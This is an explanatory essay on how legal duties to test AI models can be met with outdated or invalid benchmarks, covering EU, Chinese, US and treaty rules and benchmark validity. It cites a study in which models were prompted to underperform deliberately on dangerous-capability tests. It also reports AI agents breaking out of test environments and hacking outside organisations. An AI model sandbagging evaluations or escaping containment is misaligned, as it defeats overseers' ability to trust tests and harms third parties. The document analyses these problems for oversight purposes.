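# Hollow compliance: when duties to test AI outlast valid tests

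## What a testing duty is and how compliance with it becomes hollow

A testing duty is a requirement in a law, a binding code or a treaty to evaluate an AI model (the trained program behind a chatbot or a coding agent) or a system built around one. Lawmakers impose these duties because developers cannot tell from a model's design alone what it will be able to do. Somebody has to test the model to find out whether it can help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a company's network. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) described the European Union as the only jurisdiction at the time with the power to mandate tests of general-purpose AI models. Two years later, the US Congress had three drafts before it that would set up a federal testing regime, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026)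 in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

A test that a developer may decline is not a testing duty. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework was voluntary, so a company that stayed out of it broke no rule.

A testing duty stays in force until a legislature or regulator changes it, but the test that satisfies it can stop working within months. Developers then keep running the test and filing results that are less and less informative. Hollow compliance means meeting a testing duty with a test whose result barely changes what one should believe about the risk.

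### The five parts of a testing duty

A testing duty has five parts: who must test, what they must test, for which risk, by which method, and with what consequence. Drafters sometimes combine these in one sentence, but it helps to separate them.

The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to test general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, may also run evaluations or have independent experts run them. To identify the risks, developers can use the Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, specifies four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model,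 large-scale cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation. The chapter sets standards of rigour but lets developers choose the tests. Paskov and colleagues expected that the results could lead the AI Office to demand more information or safety measures, take a model off the market or, in extreme cases, impose a fine.

Other lawmakers design the duty differently. Of the three American drafts, one would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two would use independent verification organisations. California's frontier AI law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains.

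Four of the five parts of a testing duty are fairly stable. A new model does not remove the risk of a cyber-attack or change who is responsible for it. The object can become outdated, since a definition based on training compute will cover the wrong models once developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power. The method becomes outdated faster because it depends on the models being tested, which change every few months. Models become too capable for the tasks, the questions and answers leak into training data, and once a score matters, people work to raise it.

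Coding tests give a rough idea of how quickly a test can stop being valid. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model must fix each problem without seeing the checks that will grade its work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test, and recommended a harder one called SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI retracted that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, pass rates on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

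Neither test is a legal requirement, and coding ability only loosely counts as a dangerous capability, so the case shows little more than how quickly a test can go out of date. But legislation may not keep up with that pace. Hashim and colleagues point out that most measures in the strongest of the American drafts would take effect only after 18 months. If a legislature had written SWE-bench Verified into a law with that delay on the day the test was released, the duty to use it would have begun in the month its publisher gave it up.

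By naming no test, as the EU has done, a drafter can avoid requiring one that later becomes outdated. But the developer must then choose a test, and that test becomes outdated just as quickly.

### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is any structured procedure for finding out what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, for example, testers play the attacker and try to make the model misbehave. A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation that people use to compare models, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems and counts an answer as right if it matches the reference exactly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, notes that GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. That ability has to be inferred from a model's answers to the school problems, and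 the inference can be wrong.

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion that somebody draws from it. It comes in several kinds.

Internal validity is accuracy within the test itself. SWE-Bench Pro lacked it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, some because hidden checks required details missing from the instructions, so correct solutions failed. Other faults inflated the models' scores. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

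External validity is the degree to which a result under test conditions holds in real use. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3. Meta tested how readily the model complied with harmful requests, but did not account for users removing its safeguards, which they can do cheaply with some further training. The result may have been accurate for the model as tested, but it was a poor guide to what people could do with the model themselves.

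Construct validity asks whether a test captures the concept it names. A construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly in the way one measures a person's height, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts it; "bias" is one. A benchmark called BBQ tests for bias with little scenes: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that the text does not settle it. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that just reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. (Some authors, Paskov and colleagues among them, treat construct validity as a part of external validity.)

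A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, as happened with HumanEval, a programming test. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) caution in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that if the benchmark was valid, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the task. Saturation becomes a problem when models' scores converge but their abilities still differ.

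Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. OpenAI compared it to showing students the exam in advance, and found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. One way to detect contamination is to reword the questions, since a model that has memorised the published items does better on the original wording, whereas one that has the skill does equally well on both versions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses this method and reports the finding in its title. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), however, found that some rankings changed once leaked items earned no credit. This disagreement matters less for a testing duty with a fixed pass mark, because an inflated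 score can let a model pass whether or not its rank changes.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, using tools, better prompts, more computing time or further training. The research group Epoch AI judges that scores on SWE-bench Verified depend as much on the scaffold, the software testers build around a model, as on the model's raw ability. A tester who puts little effort into elicitation will therefore underestimate what the model can do.

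Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model might use this ability to under-perform on evaluations, which the Code lists under deception.

Whether a fault in a test makes a model look safer depends on what the test measures. In a test of dangerous ability, a low score is reassuring, so a model can falsely pass if the checks reject correct answers, the testers make too little effort to draw out its abilities, or it deliberately under-performs. Contamination has the opposite effect, making the model look more dangerous. In a test of good conduct, such as refusing harmful requests, a high score is reassuring, so contamination can produce a false pass. Anyone judging a test should establish which score is reassuring before asking how bad the test's faults are.

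### What a pass tells you

The definition of hollow compliance depends on belief, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous in some defined way, and that a sound test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. Later the test decays, for any of the reasons above, until it passes 85% of dangerous models, while still passing 90% of safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results are as follows.

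| | Sound test | Decayed test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass (of 200) | 20 | 170 |
| Safe models that pass (of 800) | 720 | 720 |
| All models that pass | 740 | 890 |
| Chance that a model which passes is dangerous | 2.7% | 19.1% |
| Chance that a model which fails is dangerous | 69.2% | 27.3% |

The chance that a model is dangerous after passing a test is the number of dangerous models that pass divided by the number of all models that pass. Before any test, a regulator should put the chance of danger at 20%. A pass on the sound test lowers it to 2.7% (20 out of 740), and a regulator might reasonably base a release decision on that. A pass on the decayed test lowers it only to 19.1% (170 out of 890), which is too small a change to base any decision on. The paperwork is identical in both cases.

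How much a pass should change the estimated chance that a model is dangerous depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. With the sound test, a safe model is nine times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. With the decayed test, the rates are 90% and 85%, and if they were equal, a pass would leave the estimate at 20%. Compliance can therefore be more or less hollow. If half the dangerous models passed, the estimate after a pass would be 12.2%, and people could disagree about whether that was hollow. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that real scores are not useless, but that how informative they are depends on the benchmark's age, exposure, difficulty and governance.

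This kind of decay is also hard for the people involved to notice. Developers of safe models see no change, since 720 of their 800 models pass either way. Failure also becomes weaker evidence of danger. Most models that fail the sound test are dangerous, but 80 of the 110 that fail the decayed test are safe, so the burden of the duty falls mainly on developers of safe models.

In practice nobody knows these rates or the share of models that are dangerous. A regulator who accepts a pass still assumes something about these figures, and without evidence that the test is valid, that assumption is a guess.

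### Non-compliance, fraud and honest failure

People confuse hollow compliance with three other things, and each calls for a different response.

A developer who runs no test does not comply with the duty, but one who runs a decayed test provides almost no more evidence. With no test the estimate stays at 20%, and a pass on the decayed test lowers it only to 19.1%. A regulator who finds no report has reason to ask for one, whereas a hollow report can appear to meet the need. The two cases may also differ in law, depending on the wording of the duty. A worthless evaluation can satisfy a duty only to "evaluate", but running a decayed test may itself be a breach if the duty requires validity, as the Code does for its signatories.

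Fraud involves deception, such as inventing a score or rigging the model to get the desired one, whereas in hollow compliance every statement in the file can be true. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers might try to escape regulation by deliberately understating a model's abilities. It cites a 2024 experiment that shows this is possible, in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. Inspectors can expose an invented score by running the test again, but a hollow test will produce the same pass each time. A developer who chooses a test because they know it has decayed falls between fraud and hollow compliance. Nothing in that developer's file need be false either, and whether the choice counts as misconduct depends on what the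 duty required the developer to disclose.

If a developer releases a model that has failed a valid test, this is not hollow compliance, because the test worked. In the example, a fail on the sound test raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 69.2%. Either the duty attached no consequence to a fail or nobody enforced it, and a better test would not help. It is also not hollow compliance when a dangerous model passes a sound test, as 20 of the 200 dangerous models do in the example, because the regulator had good reason to believe the pass and was unlucky.

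## Establishing what the law or treaty requires of the test

A testing duty can become outdated wherever its text requires a particular method. A reader can find these places by checking which words describe the test, who can change those words, and what events force a new test. A pass rate in a statute stays the same until the legislature amends it. A standards committee can usually revise a technical standard faster, and a company can rewrite its own testing policy faster still. A phrase such as "state of the art" never needs amending, because its meaning changes with the field, but somebody has to decide what it meant on the day of the test.

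### A fixed method in China

China comes closest to prescribing the test itself. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must carry out a security assessment before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document, TC260-003, that sets out what the assessment involves. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, so its force comes from the required assessment it supports.

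TC260-003 requires each provider to compile a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, most of which concern chatbot output that violates official values, discriminates, or infringes other people's rights. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a provider cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

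The sampling method is sound. A model that gives acceptable answers to only 88% of the bank has at most about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on a random 1,000 questions. But the sample shows only how the model does on the bank, which the provider writes. The document sets the pass mark but not the difficulty of the questions, so a 90% pass rate could be demanding or trivial. Providers must also keep the banks up to date, which slows the decay, but they choose the new questions too.

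### Disclosure laws, outside verifiers and a treaty

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but it does not prescribe a test. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of those assessments, including the results and the extent to which outsiders took part.

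Under SB 53, the developer sets the test method in its own framework. If it names a benchmark there, it must keep running that benchmark until it changes the framework, which it must review at least once a year. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of making a material change. A developer can therefore replace a broken test quickly, but it can just as quickly replace a demanding test with an easy one. The law sets no standard of validity, so a developer that runs a decayed test and describes it accurately has complied. This makes disclosure laws the easiest kind to satisfy without valid testing. Their value depends on whether anybody reads the disclosures and objects.

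New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the Californian model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law.

Other proposals would have an outsider do the testing or judge it. A Massachusetts Senate provision, not yet law, would require an independent evaluation every four months. That interval is short by legislative standards and would keep results recent, but it would not by itself keep the test valid, since an evaluator could run the same saturated benchmark each time.

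Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with outside certifiers and auditors. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. The private body would have set the testing method, so the rules that could go out of date would have been that body's rather than the statute's. A certifier that depends on developers for business also has a reason not to make its tests much harder than a rival's.

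Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024. One required testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and another required a conformity assessment, which the developer, a third party or a public body could carry out. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, places its duty on states. Article 16 requires each party to adopt measures for identifying and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must include, "where appropriate", a requirement to test AI systems before first use and again after significant modification. The treaty doesn't specify a test method, a pass mark or who should do the testing. Negotiators from dozens of countries would have struggled to agree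 on these, and a benchmark is harder to remove from a treaty than from a statute. The wording will therefore last, but a state could satisfy it with a domestic law that sets very weak requirements for the test. Anyone working under the convention has to read the national measure to find out what the test must achieve.

### The EU's open standard, clause by clause

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to document adversarial testing. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. A regulation of 8 July 2026 amended the Act, so older copies may be out of date. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital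 Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes.

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice largely determines what "state of the art" means in practice for companies that have signed the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

Measure 3.2 requires signatories to run evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", with methods appropriate to the model and the risk. It lists examples, including benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task, but none is compulsory. Only open-ended testing is compulsory, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of the model's abilities. This gives the developer a chance to find problems that a fixed set of questions misses because its writers didn't think of them.

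Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For internal validity, examples of evidence in the glossary include adequate sample sizes, repeated runs under different conditions and steps to keep test data out of training. For external validity, a signatory may document the test environment and how it differs from the real world. This offers limited protection, because a developer can describe a large gap between the test and the real world in detail without closing it. The reproducibility requirement doesn't rule out a hollow pass either, since the same invalid test can produce the same result each time.

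Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, requires signatories to minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out a model's full ability or that the model deceives them. Signatories must at least match the elicitation that a realistic attacker could manage, and they must test the model with the tools it is likely to have in use. The requirement to match attackers stays current because it depends on what attackers can do. If criminals learn to get more out of a model with better software around it, last year's level of effort no longer complies.

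These standards of rigour apply to the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market. During development, signatories may run lighter tests that need not meet Appendix 3. In the full assessment, they may reuse earlier work that is "still appropriate". A reviewer of a compliance file will want to know who made that judgement and on what evidence.

Measure 4.1 covers how signatories use test results to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and apply a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the test, poor elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. So a developer whose earlier tests underestimated its models should use a larger margin next time. The Code gives no figure for the margin, so two developers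 with identical results could reasonably choose different margins.

Measure 7.2 may be the most useful clause against stale tests. In its report to the AI Office, a signatory must justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer might write, for example, that its conclusion depends on the model having no access to a particular kind of hacking tool. Once such a tool becomes available, the developer cannot easily claim that the old result still holds. The clause works only if the conditions are specific. A condition such as "if capabilities change significantly" would satisfy a lenient reader but commit the developer to almost nothing.

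Measures 1.3 and 7.6 set out when a signatory must conduct another review. The Framework in the table is the developer's general plan for managing risk, and the Model Report is its file on a particular model.

| What happens | What the signatory must do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| It deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the justification | Repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report | Before the changed model goes on the market |
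| New developments materially undermine the external validity of its evaluations | Repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report | Within a "reasonable" time of becoming aware |
| Evaluation methods improve enough to undermine the justification | Repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report | Within a "reasonable" time of becoming aware |
| No particular event, but the model is among its most capable | Update the Model Report | Every six months, with exceptions |
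| No particular event | Assess whether the Framework is still adequate | Every 12 months |

The second and third rows are unusual in a legal text because they apply even when the model has not changed. If a signatory had relied on SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's discovery of broken tasks in the benchmark could be enough to oblige the signatory to reopen its assessment, since Measure 7.6 also covers any other reason to think the assessment is materially inaccurate.

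The six-monthly update is less reliable than it appears, because a signatory may skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. A test can lose validity even when the model stays the same, and the update then depends on the signatory noticing the problem. Measure 3.1 helps a little by requiring the signatory to gather outside information, and the Code suggests literature reviews and expert interviews for this. A signatory that does this properly will find it hard to claim not to know about a widely reported failure.

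### Where a hollow test could still satisfy the Code

"State of the art" is a relative standard. The Code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but even the forefront may not be good enough. In the invented example from earlier, 20% of models are dangerous and a test passes 90% of safe ones. If the best test in the world passes 60% of dangerous models, a developer who uses it has used the best method available but learned rather little, because a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to 14.3% (120 of the 840 models that pass).

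The Code answers this only in part. Appendix 3.1 requires tests to be valid as well as up to date, so a developer cannot defend an invalid test merely by showing that nobody has a better one. The safety margin should also grow as the test gets weaker. But the Code gives no clear instruction for cases in which no test can meet Appendix 3.1. Its recitals invoke the precautionary principle where the science does not permit a complete assessment, but they do not specify how much caution a developer must show.

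A second weakness is in Appendix 2.2, which describes a "similarly safe or safer" model. A developer may compare a new model with an older one that counts as safe. If the new model scores no higher on "light-weight benchmarks" of general ability and of the particular risk, and meets some further conditions, the developer can skip several duties, including bringing in external evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer need not provide the six-monthly updates either.

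Much depends on whether the benchmarks can distinguish the two models. On a saturated benchmark, both might score 96% even if the new one is considerably more dangerous. Weak elicitation of the new model would also lower its score and help it qualify. Contamination can make the exemption harder or easier to get. Leaked questions in the new model's training data raise its score, while leaked questions in the older model's data raise the score that the new one must stay under.

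The older model may not have gone through a full assessment either. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the point of comparison if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code also lets developers disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. If a developer used each exempted model as the reference for the next, minor gains could add up to a major one.

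The exemption has real safeguards. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk, and must leave a wide margin for measurement error. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The AI Office could keep the exemption narrow by enforcing these conditions strictly. But the conditions are matters of judgement, and a busy official may give too much weight to the benchmark scores, which a developer can present as figures in a table.

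Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model. It excuses them if they searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. They must then take into account the extra uncertainty from the missing evaluation. An excuse like this is reasonable, since otherwise a shortage of evaluators would keep models off the market. But qualified evaluators are likely to be scarcest for new risks, so the excuse will be easiest to use where the developer's own tests are least mature and an outside check would be most valuable.

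None of these gaps fully protects a signatory legally. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Its recitals add that every measure should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A regulator could therefore argue that a developer who relied on a saturated benchmark to use the exemption had followed the wording of the Code but still breached the duty.

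### Fixed methods or open wording

There is a good case for fixing the test method in law. Everybody knows in advance what they must do, and results from different companies are roughly comparable. Fixed rules are also easy to enforce, because an inspector with no training in machine learning can check whether a provider sampled 1,000 questions and got acceptable answers to 900. A developer who skips a required test has plainly broken the rule, but if the law only requires state-of-the-art testing, a developer whose test was poor can argue for years about what that meant. Fixed rules also limit a developer's freedom to choose a test that its model will pass.

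However, only the institution that wrote the rule can repair a fixed test once it has decayed, and tests usually decay faster than the institution acts.

Open wording lets a developer drop a broken test as soon as it learns of the fault. It also suits a field in which the developer generally knows more about its model than any official does. But it means that the party with the strongest interest in the result chooses the test. It also requires a regulator that can recognise a poor test and win the argument about it.

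I find the case for open wording stronger where the duty concerns dangerous capabilities, because comparable results are of little use once the test has stopped detecting the danger. But a drafter can choose between fixed and open wording separately for each element of a law. The EU's Code leaves the test open and fixes some of the conditions around it. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and it sets the six-month and 12-month reviews. Those figures will stay sensible for longer than any benchmark, because they concern the tester's care and don't depend on how capable the model is. A pass mark does depend on the model's capability, so it is a poor thing to fix unless someone independent also controls the questions.

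Even open wording needs revision. The Code's chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, and BCLP reports that the AI Office will review it at least that often. The chairs were particularly worried about the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25 computing operations in training. They drafted the chapter for about five to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years. That would spread a small regulator's attention across many models far behind the frontier.

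### Enforcement by the EU AI Office

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The European Commission's power to evaluate models matters most for stale tests, because the Commission need not accept the developer's choice of test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission may appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. It may also require a developer to switch off logging that could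 record the Commission's tests. This keeps the tests confidential, and a developer who never sees the questions cannot train on them. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds an infringement on first examination. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) notes that the regulation entered into force on 10 August.

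Staff are a tighter constraint than legal powers. The evaluation unit had 36 people in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the Code's chairs had endorsed a call for 100 in the AI Safety unit. They had also warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier, work that would reveal when a test had gone out of date. The Commission provided some help in June 2026 by appointing a panel of 60 independent experts whose remit includes evaluation methods (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*).

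According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The answers on external evaluation could show how often developers rely on the excuse in Appendix 3.5.

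Two incidents from the summer then took up much of the Office's attention. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. A Commission spokesman, asked about the incidents on 11 September, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. In November the Commission wanted further details, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

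By 6 December the Commission had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). There is therefore still no public decision on whether a developer's evaluation was valid, and no ruling on what "state of the art" requires. An open letter that Uuk summarises urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on what the companies declare about themselves.

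The incidents have also exposed a dispute about what the duty covers. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers models that escape during testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Code's signatories have a broader duty, because they must assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release. If the lawyers are right, the Act's testing duty would not cover some of the most capable models while they remain inside the laboratory.

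## Checking whether the test still measures the risk

Until a regulator rules on what counts as a valid evaluation, anyone who relies on a test result has to judge the test for themselves. They need to check whether the tasks relate to the risk at all, whether models have reached the maximum score, whether the models saw the questions in training, whether the testers brought out the models' full ability, and whether the models behave differently when they recognise a test.

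Checking these in order saves work, because a reviewer can judge coverage from the tasks alone, and a test that fails on coverage needs no further checking. For the later checks, the reviewer needs records that only the tester holds, such as results for each question, settings and transcripts. If the tester cannot supply the records for a check, the reviewer should treat that point as unproven.

### Coverage

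The reviewer has to ask whether any task in the test relates to the risk that the duty names. The best evidence is the tasks themselves. A reviewer can list the steps that would lead to the harm, then note which step, if any, each task tests. Coverage has failed if the harm depends on a step that no task tests, however many tasks there are.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, did something similar on a large scale for the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. They chose five benchmarks from the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. The six contain 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 by which of the Code's abilities and tendencies each question tests. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with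 the experts, labelled the whole collection.

The team then grouped the labels under the Code's four risks. The last column below picks out the labels closest to each risk.

| Risk in the Code | Questions counted towards it | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (knowledge of such threats) |
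| Cyber-attacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive hacking) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, AI research) |

Of the 844 questions under loss of control, 813 were labelled "misalignment", and most of those came from philosophy exams that test knowledge of ethical theories. The large figure for manipulation is no more reassuring, because it consists mostly of questions on bias and on hallucination (stating false things as fact). The study counts many ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination because a model can get them wrong.

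The percentages mostly describe two benchmarks, because 89% of the questions come from BBQ and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). The experts' sample was also too small to show how well Gemini spots rare topics. If only 17 questions in 194,955 concern weapons of mass destruction, a sample of 597 probably contains none. The zeros are still believable, because nobody designed these six benchmarks to test for loss of control.

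A more serious limit is that the study covered only six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out specialised tests, including SecureBio, which by their own count both OpenAI and Anthropic used. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identifies 40 benchmarks for the safety of agents alone, published between April 2023 and March 2026. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) overstates the finding by citing the study as showing zero coverage across all public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues' study supports the narrower conclusion, still useful to a regulator, that a file relying on scores from well-known general benchmarks contains almost no evidence about weapons, hacking or loss of control.

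Tests presented as safety benchmarks have gaps too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81%) test only for known problems with fixed triggers, such as a stock list of prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new examples of known problems, five cover failures that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers usually ignore, and two look for problems that nobody had foreseen. In 143, the model responds to a single message, although real conversations and agent tasks often involve many. Only 72 list the risks they cover, so reviewers have to infer them from the tasks in the rest. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and describes the exact counts as indicative.

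Even a test of the right risk may measure it in a misleading unit. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make such requests in real conversations. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But requests for sexual content were also about 120 times as common in real use, so the model would fail on them roughly 800 times as often. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) This method suits common harms, but a single answered request could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so for catastrophic risks the frequency of requests matters less than what the model can do.

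Testers can find tasks that measure nothing with little effort by running them on a program that takes no action. Caban cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In that study, do-nothing agents passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. Such a program would also do very well on many tests of conduct, since it never does harm. Testers should therefore confirm that a model was able to do the harmful thing before giving it credit for good conduct.

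### Ceiling

A test with good coverage can still be too easy, so the reviewer needs to know whether it could reveal the difference the decision depends on. The reviewer can usually work this out from the number of questions and the scores. These give the standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce.

Suppose that an old model, already on the market, scores 96% on a test of 200 questions and a new one scores 98%. The standard error of the difference is

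√(0.96 × 0.04 / 200 + 0.98 × 0.02 / 200) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. By a common rule of thumb, a difference should be about twice its standard error before anyone treats it as real. Here the difference is 2 points, barely more than one standard error, so the test cannot rank the two models. On questions like these, the new model might be a point worse than the old one or 5 points better.

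The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Since both models answered the same questions, a reviewer who has the results for each question can make a more precise comparison. The old model got eight questions wrong and the new one four. The evidence of a real difference is strongest if the new model's four errors are all among the old model's eight, so that the models differ on only four questions, all of which the new model got right. Even then the evidence is weak, because if the models were equally good, all four questions would favour the same model one time in eight, just as four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

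More questions would help, but testers would need about 1,140 for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. With 580 questions, that difference would be twice its standard error. Harder questions are more efficient. If the same two models scored 50% and 70% on 200 harder questions, the 20-point difference would be more than four times its standard error of 4.8 points.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* gives the reason as a formula. A question's power to separate models is

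φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z measures how far the question has leaked or developers have trained towards it. The function φ is largest at zero, so a question separates the best models most clearly when its difficulty matches their ability. As models improve, c rises and an easy question contributes less and less.

Models have now reached the maximum score on at least one test of a dangerous ability. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a September 2026 model, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. That score is good evidence that the model can do the tasks in ExploitBench. But the test can no longer show how much further the model's abilities go, or whether its successor is more dangerous.

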